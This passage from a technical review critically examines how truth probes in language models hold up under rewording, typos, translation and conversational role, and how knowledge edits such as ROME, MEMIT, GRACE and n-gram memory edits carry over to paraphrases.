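The size of the slopes is hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardized, but in a regression with one predictor a standardized slope equals the correlation and can't be lower than −1, so a value of −5.30 must be on some other scale.

The scale matters when comparing models. Suppose the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in two models, while perplexity rises by 80 in one and by 40 in the other. Without standardization, the second model's slope is twice as steep, although both probes lost the same amount of AUC. Larger models usually predict odd text better, which could partly explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama looks the least robust. P(True) gave a much gentler slope for that model on MMLU, −0.92.

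The flat slopes for Gemma are also doubtful evidence of robustness. With the linear probe, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe that never learned to separate true from false in any version would give the same result. Haller and colleagues leave the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason, since its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59 and had little room to fall.

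For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the paper reports a slope of −1.76 across 11 subjects and −0.53 across all subjects for the same kind of probe. Three of the 11 are the high-school history subjects, whose individual slopes are between −1.80 and −2.04. The choice of subjects therefore probably explains part of the difference, but the researchers don't discuss it. The steepest decline they report for this model would be unremarkable if they had used all subjects throughout.

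They also compared MMLU subjects, and better coverage in the training data didn't seem to make a model more robust. Questions on electrical engineering had a high perplexity, 19.3, but a slope of only −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80. However, the AUC for electrical engineering started at 0.64, so it had little room to fall. History questions are also more than ten times as long, and tokens late in a long text are easier to predict, so the low perplexity for history may reflect length more than the amount of history in the training data.

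Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity even for a single dataset. The researchers checked it with OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often the six-token sequences in their statements appeared in that data. Across the versions of the simple statements, the logarithm of the average count correlated with perplexity at −0.69, which leaves about half the variation unexplained. The slope for OLMo remained clear when they used the counts instead of perplexity.

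Translation doesn't fit the pattern. It hardly changed perplexity, but it lowered the AUC more than the other alterations did for the same change in perplexity. Unusual text can't explain the drop, because a French sentence can be ordinary French. The drop may have more to do with how much the model learned about the subject in French.

### Questions the model can answer, and negation

A probe can't find a truth value that the model never learned, so the researchers repeated the MMLU analysis with only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher throughout but fell about as steeply, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline. The slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for all of them. With P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59, respectively.

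But the model had answered these questions in their original wording. It would have been more revealing to select questions that it could still answer after the alteration, which the researchers didn't do. If the probe failed on an altered question that the model answered correctly, the model would still have the fact, and the probe would be applied to the wrong place. If the model's answer was also wrong, the probe's failure would reflect a real difficulty in the model. A model can also get some questions right by luck when it chooses among four options.

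Negating the simple statements didn't change the AUC of the retrained linear probe or neural network, so Levinstein and Herrmann's result seems to concern the trained probe. The hidden states still separated true from false after negation, though perhaps along a different direction, as *Truth is Universal* would predict. P(True) did get worse on negated statements, so the hidden states contained a distinction that P(True) didn't fully reflect.

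### Whether noise destroys the fact or the reading of the sentence

A model that can't classify "Pars is the capitl of Frnace" may have stored the capital of France but failed to recognize "Frnace". Typos split familiar words into unusual tokens, and in the recall pathway that Geva and colleagues described, information about a subject builds up at the last token of its name. If the name is garbled, the model may never begin to retrieve that information.

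Reading failures alone could produce a large fall in AUC. Suppose typos make half the statements unintelligible to the model, and the probe gives these a neutral score but classifies all the others perfectly. A true statement would then score higher than a false one unless both were unintelligible, in which case they would tie. Ties would make up a quarter of the pairs and each counts as half, so the AUC would be 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875, even though every fact was still in the weights.

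Some alterations may even change whether a statement is true. Replacing one letter turns Iran into Iraq, and changing a digit can make a correct date wrong. Such cases are probably uncommon, but the original label would then be wrong, and a probe that classified the altered statement correctly would be counted as failing.

The position of the probe could matter too. The last word of "Paris is the capital of France" completes the fact, but inverted word order can leave a verb or an auxiliary at the end. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best for the original statements and used it for all the altered ones. If the model needs more layers to process unusual text, truth might become readable a few layers later. Searching every layer and several positions for each version would show how much of the drop in probe performance comes from these choices.

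Two comparisons would help show whether a probe fails because the model misread the sentence or because it doesn't know the fact. One is to put the same number of typos either in the subject's name or in the surrounding words. If the probe failed only when the typos were in the name, the model would be failing to identify the subject. The other is to have the model write a corrected version of the sentence and then probe the correction. If the probe worked on the correction, that would show that the model could both understand the noisy sentence and judge the fact, even if it hadn't done so by the end of the first reading.

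None of the alterations in English is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and look unfamiliar enough. Their results are good evidence that noise and unusual syntax interfere with the judgement of truth, but weak evidence that an ordinary paraphrase such as "Paris is France's capital" would.

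### Two tests of paraphrase with opposite results

Two papers from 2026 test an old probe on what they call paraphrases. The probe fails almost completely in one and seems hardly affected in the other.

Zolfaghari (2026) reports this failure in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. She fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, which had 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy learned correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the other learned plausible but wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' hidden states with an AUC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then applied the direction learned by the probes to 106 held-out questions that she had reworded in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59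 for every model and every kind of rewording. She concludes that the direction depends heavily on the questions' surface phrasing.

This probe separates two models that have had different training, not true from false statements within one model. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data that had nothing to do with honesty, and a probe could also tell those apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.99 to 1.00). Fine-tuning leaves a recognizable trace whatever the data contains. She found that this trace points in a different direction from the one associated with honesty, but she couldn't fully rule out that it helped the probe.

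Her other results also make it unlikely that phrasing explains the whole drop. The same kind of probe, trained on TruthfulQA, reached an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU in four of the five models, even though MMLU has completely different questions. If the probe depended on the phrasing of its training questions, it should have done worse on MMLU than on paraphrases of TruthfulQA. The three kinds of rewording also gave results within 0.02 of each other for each model, although replacing a few words changes a question much less than restructuring it.

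A simpler possible explanation is that the probe had learned to recognize particular fine-tuned copies, so it might fail on new copies whatever the wording. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and says that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from the main ones. She reports no AUC for the original questions with the paraphrase-test copies, and without it we can't tell how much of the drop came from rewording.

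In the successful case, Cho and colleagues trained a probe in Qwen2-7B on right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on different questions. Each test answer appeared in its original form and in four versions that began with a stock phrase ("The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,"). The AUC was 0.926, which they describe as a modest degradation from 0.998 on the training answers.

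Even that overstates the effect of the rewording, because the test questions were also new. On new questions with the original wording, probes in the same model scored 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the method, so the stock phrases seem to have barely lowered the score. But they barely count as paraphrases, because the answer stayed the same, and so did the words immediately before its last token, where the probe read the hidden state.

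Cho and colleagues also report that the difference between right and wrong answers produced 17 times as much variance as the choice of phrase. They measured this in a subspace they had chosen because it separated right answers from wrong ones, so a large ratio was to be expected.

| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the probe separates | Two fine-tuned copies of a model | Right and wrong answers in one model |
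| What changed | The question, and possibly the copies | Mostly a stock phrase before the answer |
| Hidden state | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| AUC without rewording | At least 0.9997, with the main copies | About 0.91 to 0.94 on new questions |
| AUC after rewording | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.926 |

The two results are compatible because the probes measure different things and the rewordings differ greatly in size. Neither result shows how well a truth probe would work on an ordinary paraphrase of a statement.

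### When the total stays the same but single facts move

Mahaut and colleagues had come closer to that test in 2024. They used eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They based the true statements on facts from Wikipedia, such as that Victor Hugo was born in France, and made false ones by replacing the object with another of the same kind, such as France with China. They trained a small neural network to separate 27,000 true statements from as many false ones, using the hidden state at the 24th layer.

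One of the eight models, the instruction-tuned Mixtral, also wrote ten paraphrases of each test statement. The researchers removed duplicates and used a separate model to check that each paraphrase and its original implied each other, which left about eight paraphrases per statement. They applied the probe without retraining it.

The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for guessing when half the statements are true. On the original statements, the probe scored between 0.87 and 0.96 in seven of the eight models. Scores varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points across the sets of paraphrases for all the methods compared. On average, then, a direction learned from one wording still separated true statements from false ones in other wordings.

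The scores for single facts were less stable. For each fact, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the probe's scores over its paraphrases. It was close to zero for many facts but much higher for many others, reaching 0.5 and in a few cases 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means roughly that the probe rated half the paraphrases as certainly true and half as certainly false.

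Both findings can hold because new errors on some facts are offset by corrected errors on others. If a probe judges 100 facts, each worded eight ways, and gets five wrong in each set of wordings, it is 95% accurate on every set. But if it never gets the same fact wrong twice, it misjudges 40 of the 100 facts in at least one wording. GPT-4.1's answers showed a similar pattern, with a stable average and many individual changes.

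Mahaut and colleagues attribute the changes in the probe's scores to the models, which they say are too sensitive to how a claim is worded. The experiment can't establish this, because they trained the probe only on the original wording. The probe may have learned some features of that wording, so a paraphrase that changes those features would change the score even if the model represented the fact the same way. Errors in the paraphrases would also make the scores vary more. Retraining the probe on several wordings of each fact, then testing it on a wording left out of training, would show how much the scores still change.

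A probe trained on English also worked on translations, scoring 0.73 to 0.91 on French and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish, depending on the model. It did best in models with 40 billion parameters or more and in a smaller Mistral model tuned to follow instructions. This seems hard to reconcile with Haller and colleagues' finding that translation damages the separation between true and false statements even after retraining. The two studies used different models, statements and amounts of training data for the probe, so one can't tell which difference matters. At the least, translation doesn't always stop the original probe from telling true statements from false ones.

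These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by rewording. The result is still the best evidence here about ordinary paraphrases, and it suggests that models represent truth in mostly the same way across different wordings. They could still store the fact itself separately for each wording, since separate stores can lead to similar hidden states.

### Directions that are partly shared

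A probe trained on one kind of statement may combine a direction that works for all kinds with another that works only for that kind. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models contain many truth directions, which vary in how generally they apply. They tested different kinds of truth, not different wordings, but the same structure could explain why a probe loses only some of its accuracy when statements are reworded.

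The experiments mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and moral judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on cases where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert, and on statements that follow an instruction to speak as a dishonest person. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so failed transfer doesn't show that a shared direction is missing.

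The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that takes into account how much the hidden states vary in each direction. For probes w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, it is:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Suppose each hidden state consists of two independent numbers, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) give scores that mostly agree, because the first number dominates both. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the scores mostly disagree. Adjusting the cosine for the variances gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.

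The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of the probes was trained on that kind of data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect one must also do well. The result is still a useful warning for studies of rewording, since two probes trained on different wordings may point in quite different directions and yet classify statements the same way.

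A probe that succeeds after training on all the datasets at once is weak evidence of a common code, because a classifier with thousands of dimensions can combine separate directions. Cho and colleagues ran a stricter test with four datasets, training on three and testing on the fourth. Averaged over three test datasets, the AUC for Qwen2-7B rose from 0.66 with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA to 0.91 with the combined probe, and for Mistral 7B from 0.39 to 0.81. The combined probe must therefore rely on something the datasets have in common. The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing, but the reason is unclear because they were smaller than the other models and also weren't tuned to follow instructions.

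Ying and colleagues also looked for the specific directions. They removed several general directions from the hidden states and then trained a new probe on each kind of truth. These probes remained accurate on their own kind but fell towards chance on the other kinds. When the researchers added such specific directions to the hidden states, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Adding the general direction made the model slightly worse at this.

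If rewording works similarly, a probe trained on many wordings could find a direction that is stable under paraphrase but that the model hardly uses when it answers. The probe would be a good detector, but we would learn little from its stability about how the model recalls facts.

### When the same question gives the opposite reading

A truth probe can also fail when the question doesn't change at all. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a factuality direction behaves as a conversation goes on, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They put yes/no questions to the model, supplied each possible answer in turn, and took the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear classifier learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is its score for answer a to question q, the margin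 over a set of questions is:

margin = Σ (φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer))

The margin is positive when the direction separates the answers correctly and negative when it has them reversed.

In a first experiment, a user told the model it was opposite day, and two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin became negative, so the direction seemed to track the expected answer rather than the factual one. The researchers then added opposite-day questions to the classifier's training data, still labelling the factual answers as factual. The new direction worked whether or not the prompt reversed the answers.

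They then gave the model transcripts of longer conversations. In one it discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A conversation the researchers held with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so it didn't matter that another model had written the original transcript.

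The probe still worked on general questions, so the change was specific to the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way. Before the chakra conversation, it chose the factual answer to 78% of the questions about chakras, and afterwards to none of them, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe didn't reveal a judgement of the facts that stayed the same while the answers changed.

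Lampinen and colleagues think the model was representing what is true for the role it was playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung with the side the model had to take. Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. The change was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and because they read the model's state after the answer appeared, they couldn't check whether this direction influences what the model says.

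A new phrasing can also suggest a role or point of view, which complicates studies of rewording. "Is it true that chakras store energy?" and "As every healer knows, chakras store energy, don't they?" ask about the same claim, but the second prompts the model to answer as a healer would. A probe could give opposite readings for the two even if the model interpreted both correctly and had stored the fact only once. To rule this out, a researcher would need to check that the two questions suggest the same role and point of view, as well as that they have the same meaning.

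## What it shows when an edited fact does not carry over to rephrasings

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. The edited model may answer "Paris" to the wording used for the edit and still answer "Seattle" to a rephrasing. This can happen even if the model stored the fact only once, because an edit affects only those prompts that produce a suitable hidden state. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model had a second copy of the fact, stored for the other wording, that the edit missed.

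### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, based their editing method on an experiment they call causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the subject's name, and the model usually loses the answer.
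- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one position and one layer.

The effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(answer | noise, one clean state) − P(answer | noise)

In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

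Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall the subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues described a largely similar recall pathway a year later. However, Meng and colleagues did not compare traces for different wordings of the same fact.

### The rank-one edit

If those blocks store the fact, changing one of them should change the answer. The method that Meng and colleagues built to test this is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward block as a key k and the block's output as a value v. With the neurons' output vectors as the columns of a matrix W, Wk = v. (This key describes the prompt. It is different from the fixed vector kᵢ that belongs to a single neuron.)

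To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first record the key k\* at the last token of "Space Needle" in one chosen layer. They then search for a value v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. The search leaves the weights alone, and it includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. Finally, they change W so that k\* produces v\*:

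Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The researchers estimate the matrix C, an uncentred covariance, from the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. It records the directions in which keys commonly point. Of all the changes to W that make it map k\* to v\*, this one alters the outputs for those other keys least.

### How much of the edit reaches a rephrasing

A rephrasing may produce a different key k at the subject. Multiplying it by the edited matrix gives:

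Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*)

s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The rephrasing therefore receives the same change as the edited wording, multiplied by the share s(k), which is the overlap between the two keys weighted by the inverse of C. For example, if C is the identity matrix, the edited key is (1, 0) and the rephrasing's key is (0.8, 0.6), then the share is 0.8 and the rephrasing receives 80% of the change.

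Whether 80% of the change is enough to switch the answer depends on how far the old answer led. Suppose Seattle led Paris by 4 logits before the edit, the full change shifts the balance 6 logits toward Paris, and smaller changes have proportionally smaller effects. Paris then leads by 2 in the edited wording. In a rephrasing where 80% of the change carries over, the balance shifts by 4.8 and Paris leads by 0.8. In another where 60% carries over, it shifts by 3.6 and Seattle still leads by 0.4. Edit generalization counts the first rephrasing as a success and the second as a failure, although this model stores the fact once and the edit reached both rephrasings.

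The weighting by C⁻¹ can reduce the share a lot, even when the two keys have a high cosine similarity. If the keys are exchanged, so that the edited key is (0.8, 0.6) and the rephrasing's is (1, 0), the share with the identity matrix is again 0.8. But if C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻¹k\* is (0.2, 0.6), and the share is 0.2/0.52, or 38%. The two keys overlap only in their first number, which is also large for many unrelated prompts. ROME gives that number less weight to protect other facts, so the rephrasing loses more than half of its share.

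MEMIT, a follow-up to ROME from largely the same researchers, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give its objective as:

minimize ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖² + λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖²

K_E and V_E contain the keys and new values of the edits, K₀ contains the keys of facts to preserve, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With a single edit in a single layer, and C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the share works out as:

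s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (λ + k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Even the edited wording now receives slightly less than the full change. A rephrasing receives the same fraction of the edited wording's change as it does in ROME.

### Averaging the key over random prefixes

The key at "Space Needle" depends on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues generate 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, put each one before the subject, and average the resulting keys to get k\*.

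Suppose two prefixes produce the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and C is again the identity. An edit made with the first key alone gives the second prompt only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 of the change. An edit made with the average key, (0.8, 0), gives both prompts the full change, because averaging removes the part of the key that depends on the context and keeps the part that identifies the subject.

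It can do so only for the kinds of context that the prefixes contain. Random text will seldom put a phrase like "The birthplace of" just before a name, so relation-first wordings may still produce keys with a small share. MEMIT's prefixes begin with a few common words, such as "The", "Because" and "I", and Park and colleagues argue that text like this has little influence on the fact being edited.

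### Rephrasings that produce the same key

Wordings that begin with the same name, such as "Adriaan Pauw was born in" and "Adriaan Pauw is native to", produce the same key and receive the same change. If an edit works for one and fails for the other, the difference must arise in later layers rather than from mismatched keys. For example, ROME optimizes v\* with only one wording of the relation, so the attention heads that respond to "is native to" may not extract the new birthplace from a value tuned for "was born in".

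The usual paraphrase scores mix these two kinds of failure. Many of them come from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, note that its paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name but deliberately put unrelated text before the sentence. The relation's wording and the key both change, so the score can't show which change caused a failure. It also doesn't test whether an edit carries over to other names for the same subject.

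A shared key causes the opposite problem, in which an edit also affects questions about other facts. "Adriaan Pauw died in" has the same key at the name as a prompt about his birthplace, so it receives all of a change meant for the birthplace. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with MEMIT and then asked about a different relation of the same subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the model assigned a higher probability to the newly written answer than to the correct one. The figure was 18% to 21% when they asked about the same relation for a different subject.

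Ye and colleagues conclude that the edit is ambiguous. The researchers intend it as a rule about one subject and one relation, but the model may learn something closer to "when this name appears, favour the new answer". That rule would also produce high scores on paraphrases. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the fact the same way across wordings, unless the model still gives its old answers to questions about the subject's other properties.

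### Editing works where tracing does not find the fact

Researchers often take a successful edit as a sign that they have found where the model stores the fact. If so, edits should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They applied ROME to each fact at nine layers, including the default layer 6, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer.

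The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing located many facts around layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, and the edits still worked.

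Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. In that version, tracing predicted success but explained only a small part of the variance.

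An edit can work far from where the model stores the original fact because it doesn't have to replace that fact. ROME adds a vector to the hidden state at the subject's name, and later layers carry it forward, where it can outweigh the old information. That information is still in the model, so it can outweigh the added vector when a rephrasing receives only a small share of it. If the model gives the old answer to a rephrasing, this therefore doesn't show that it stored a separate copy of the fact for that wording.

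### Scores under stricter tests

In the first tests, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit one fact at a time. On 10,000 question-and-answer records from zsRE, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited statements. On CounterFact, they reported that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and remained specific to the subject, while earlier methods managed only one or the other.

Many later tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each next one. This makes an edit look better than it is. On a three-token answer, a model that gets the first token wrong can still get the other two right and score 67% if the test counts tokens. In free generation, it would give the wrong answer. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) tested ten editing methods with free generation on two datasets and three models. Every method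 had marked weaknesses on at least some of the paper's four criteria, which include reliability on the edited prompt and generalization to paraphrases. Most methods got much worse as the number of edits rose from 10 to 100.

An edit can also fail when other text comes before the question. Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED, which puts a natural sentence before each edited prompt. For example, after an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, the model might read "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before "Tim Cook, who works for". MEMIT's edits succeeded in 90.9% of cases without such a sentence. In a separate run on 5,000 cases, they succeeded in 69.1% when the sentence contained a rare word closely tied to the old answer.

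The context could have this effect in two ways, neither of which requires a second copy of the edited fact. The word "iPhone" comes before "Tim Cook", so it changes the key and may reduce the share. It can also contribute directly to the prediction of "Apple", because the model has stored who makes the iPhone. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an additive account of recall, under which the model would add this contribution regardless of what it had stored about Tim Cook. In Park and colleagues' example, the logit lens shows that "Apple" emerges gradually in the later layers.

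The old answer's associations probably don't explain the whole drop, though. Sentences with a word tied to the new answer should have helped, but success with them was only 78.1% in the same run.

Editing can itself make a model more sensitive to context. If two contexts produce the keys k₁ and k₂, the outputs of the edited block differ by:

Ŵk₁ − Ŵk₂ = W(k₁ − k₂) + (s(k₁) − s(k₂))(v\* − Wk\*)

An edit affects different contexts by different amounts, so it can add a difference between them that the original model didn't have. Park and colleagues compared the value vectors for different prefixes before and after editing with MEMIT, and found that the vectors differed more after the edit. An edited fact may therefore depend on its wording more than the original fact did.

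### Failure to generalize and damage to the model

When researchers make hundreds of edits to the same weights, low scores may be unrelated to wording. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) wrote 839 CounterFact facts into each of three models and required exact matches in free generation. The table shows some of their results as percentages, and its last column gives the share of answers to unrelated prompts that stayed the same. AlphaEdit is a newer method that confines its changes to directions that the preserved keys don't use.

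| Method and model | Edited requests | Rephrasings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, Qwen3-8B | 97.9 | 57.1 | 20 or less |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 82.1 | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 81.3 | 32.5 |
| GRACE, Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 0.1 | 97.1 |

MEMIT is missing from the table because in Llama 2 it produced the new answer for only 5.6% of the edited requests themselves. When an edit fails on its own wording, we can't test whether it carries over to others. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, found a similar problem with real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The accuracy of ROME and MEMIT in Llama 2 7B fell rapidly within the first few hundred updates.

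Damage to the model can also raise the score on rephrasings. In Qwen3-8B, ROME's edits carried over to 57.1% of rephrasings, but at least four-fifths of the unrelated answers also changed. To measure generalization fairly, researchers should count only facts for which the edit works on the wording used to make it, and report how many unrelated answers stayed the same.

The two AlphaEdit rows show why failed rephrasings are poor evidence that a model stores separate copies of a fact for different wordings. With the same method and the same facts, 12.9% of rephrasings succeeded in Llama 2 and 81.3% in Llama 3.1. The last column suggests that the edits had a much wider effect in Llama 3.1, on related and unrelated prompts alike. That is a simpler explanation than Llama 2 storing facts by wording and Llama 3.1 mostly not doing so.

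### Edits with an explicit address

GRACE makes it easy to see which prompts an edit affects because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores hidden states from the edited prompts, each with a replacement, and uses the replacement when a new hidden state falls within a set radius of a stored one. With a stored state at (1, 0) and a radius of 0.5, the rephrasing at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.63 away, so GRACE does not apply the edit. ROME would have applied 80% of the change to the same state.

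GRACE rarely responds to a rephrasing. In tests by Li and colleagues, it kept most of its edits in Llama 2, but only 0.3% to 8.6% of rephrasings produced the new answer, depending on the dataset. Tests by He and colleagues also found it reliable on edited prompts but weak on paraphrases, which they attribute to rote memorization. GRACE leaves the model's own knowledge of the fact unchanged, however that knowledge is stored. Its failures on rephrasings depend only on how far the rephrased prompt's hidden state is from the edited prompt's and how large a radius the method allows.

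Li and colleagues' method, ALOE, adds a gate to a feed-forward block for each edit. The gate learns from paraphrases when to open, and from questions about other properties of the same subject when to stay shut. ALOE answered more than 95% of edited requests correctly and left at least 98% of unrelated answers unchanged, but it succeeded on only 22% to 47% of rephrasings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but to only 0.06 for rephrasings, so most of the failures happened because the new fact never entered the computation.

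Even a plain database has this problem. Thede and colleagues also stored each updated question and its answer outside the model, retrieved the two entries most similar to a new question, and added them to the prompt. This was almost perfect on the stored questions and 78.6% accurate on rephrasings of them. There was exactly one record of each update, so the lost accuracy must come from retrieving the wrong records or from the model's use of the right ones. (The database grew to about half a million entries, which makes a wrong match more likely than in a test with a few hundred edits.)

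### Memory keyed to the words themselves

Some recent models have a memory that uses different parameters for different wordings. At each position, the model takes the last few tokens, called an n-gram, looks up vectors for exactly that sequence in a large table, and adds them to the hidden state. DeepSeek published a design of this kind, Engram, in 2026, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs.

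Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained small models with such a table and wrote each personal fact into the rows for the last tokens of one sentence, such as "My doctor's name is Dr." Li then tested four facts with five phrasings each, including the sentence used to write the fact. The model ranked the right answer first for 10 of the 20 phrasings. Excluding the four original sentences, the edits carried over to 6 of 16 phrasings, or 38%.

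The model gave the doctor's name after "My GP is Dr.", which ends the same way as the original, but not after "Who is my doctor? Dr.". It gave a favourite spice only after the exact sentence Li had used. Writing each fact separately for all five phrasings made all five work. The test is small, but the cause of the failures is known, because a row that the model doesn't look up can't affect its output.

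Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, ran a much larger test on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which also looks up n-grams. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits by changing only the vectors for n-grams that end at the subject's name in the original prompt. The edits succeeded on 99.0% of the original prompts and 59.1% of paraphrases. An edit can carry over to a paraphrase because a short n-gram may cover just the end of the name and so match in every wording. A longer n-gram also includes the words before the name, which a paraphrase may change.

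Cai and colleagues' own method has the model write several versions of each request, then changes the vectors for the n-grams in all of them together. This raised success on unseen paraphrases to 97.0%, with almost no loss on unrelated questions. About 2% of the paraphrases still activated none of the vectors changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures. By rough arithmetic, edits failed on about three-quarters of these paraphrases and on between 1% and 2% of the others.

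The simpler method's 59.1% is close to the 57.1% that ROME achieved on the same dataset in Qwen3-8B. The match is a coincidence, because the two tests differ in their models, numbers of edits and scoring. Still, it shows that such a score reveals little, since the two methods store the fact differently. The simpler method writes it into a table keyed to exact words, while ROME writes it into an ordinary feed-forward block, where any similar key receives part of the change.

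### Forgetting that holds in only one form

Some researchers try to make a model forget a fact, for example because it is private or dangerous, by training it not to give the answer. This training can work on one wording of the question and fail on another. Suppose the old answer leads the alternatives by 4 logits on both wordings, and training lowers it by 6 on the trained one. The model no longer gives the old answer there. If the rephrasing receives only half of that change, the old answer still leads by 1 logit, and the model still gives it.

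In this example, the training left the fact in place and added something that suppresses the answer for only some wordings. A developer who tests only the trained form of the question will believe that the fact is gone, so a test of forgetting should include paraphrases, other formats and other names for the subject. If the model gives the answer in any of these tests, it still has the information, though this doesn't show that it had stored the fact twice.

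Chen and colleagues ran a somewhat different test. They erased the neurons for one wording, which removes part of the original computation. An edit that adds a suppressing change leaves that computation in place, so if the model still gives the old answer to a rephrased question, that is weaker evidence that the fact is stored separately for different wordings.

### What a failed edit can reveal about the original model

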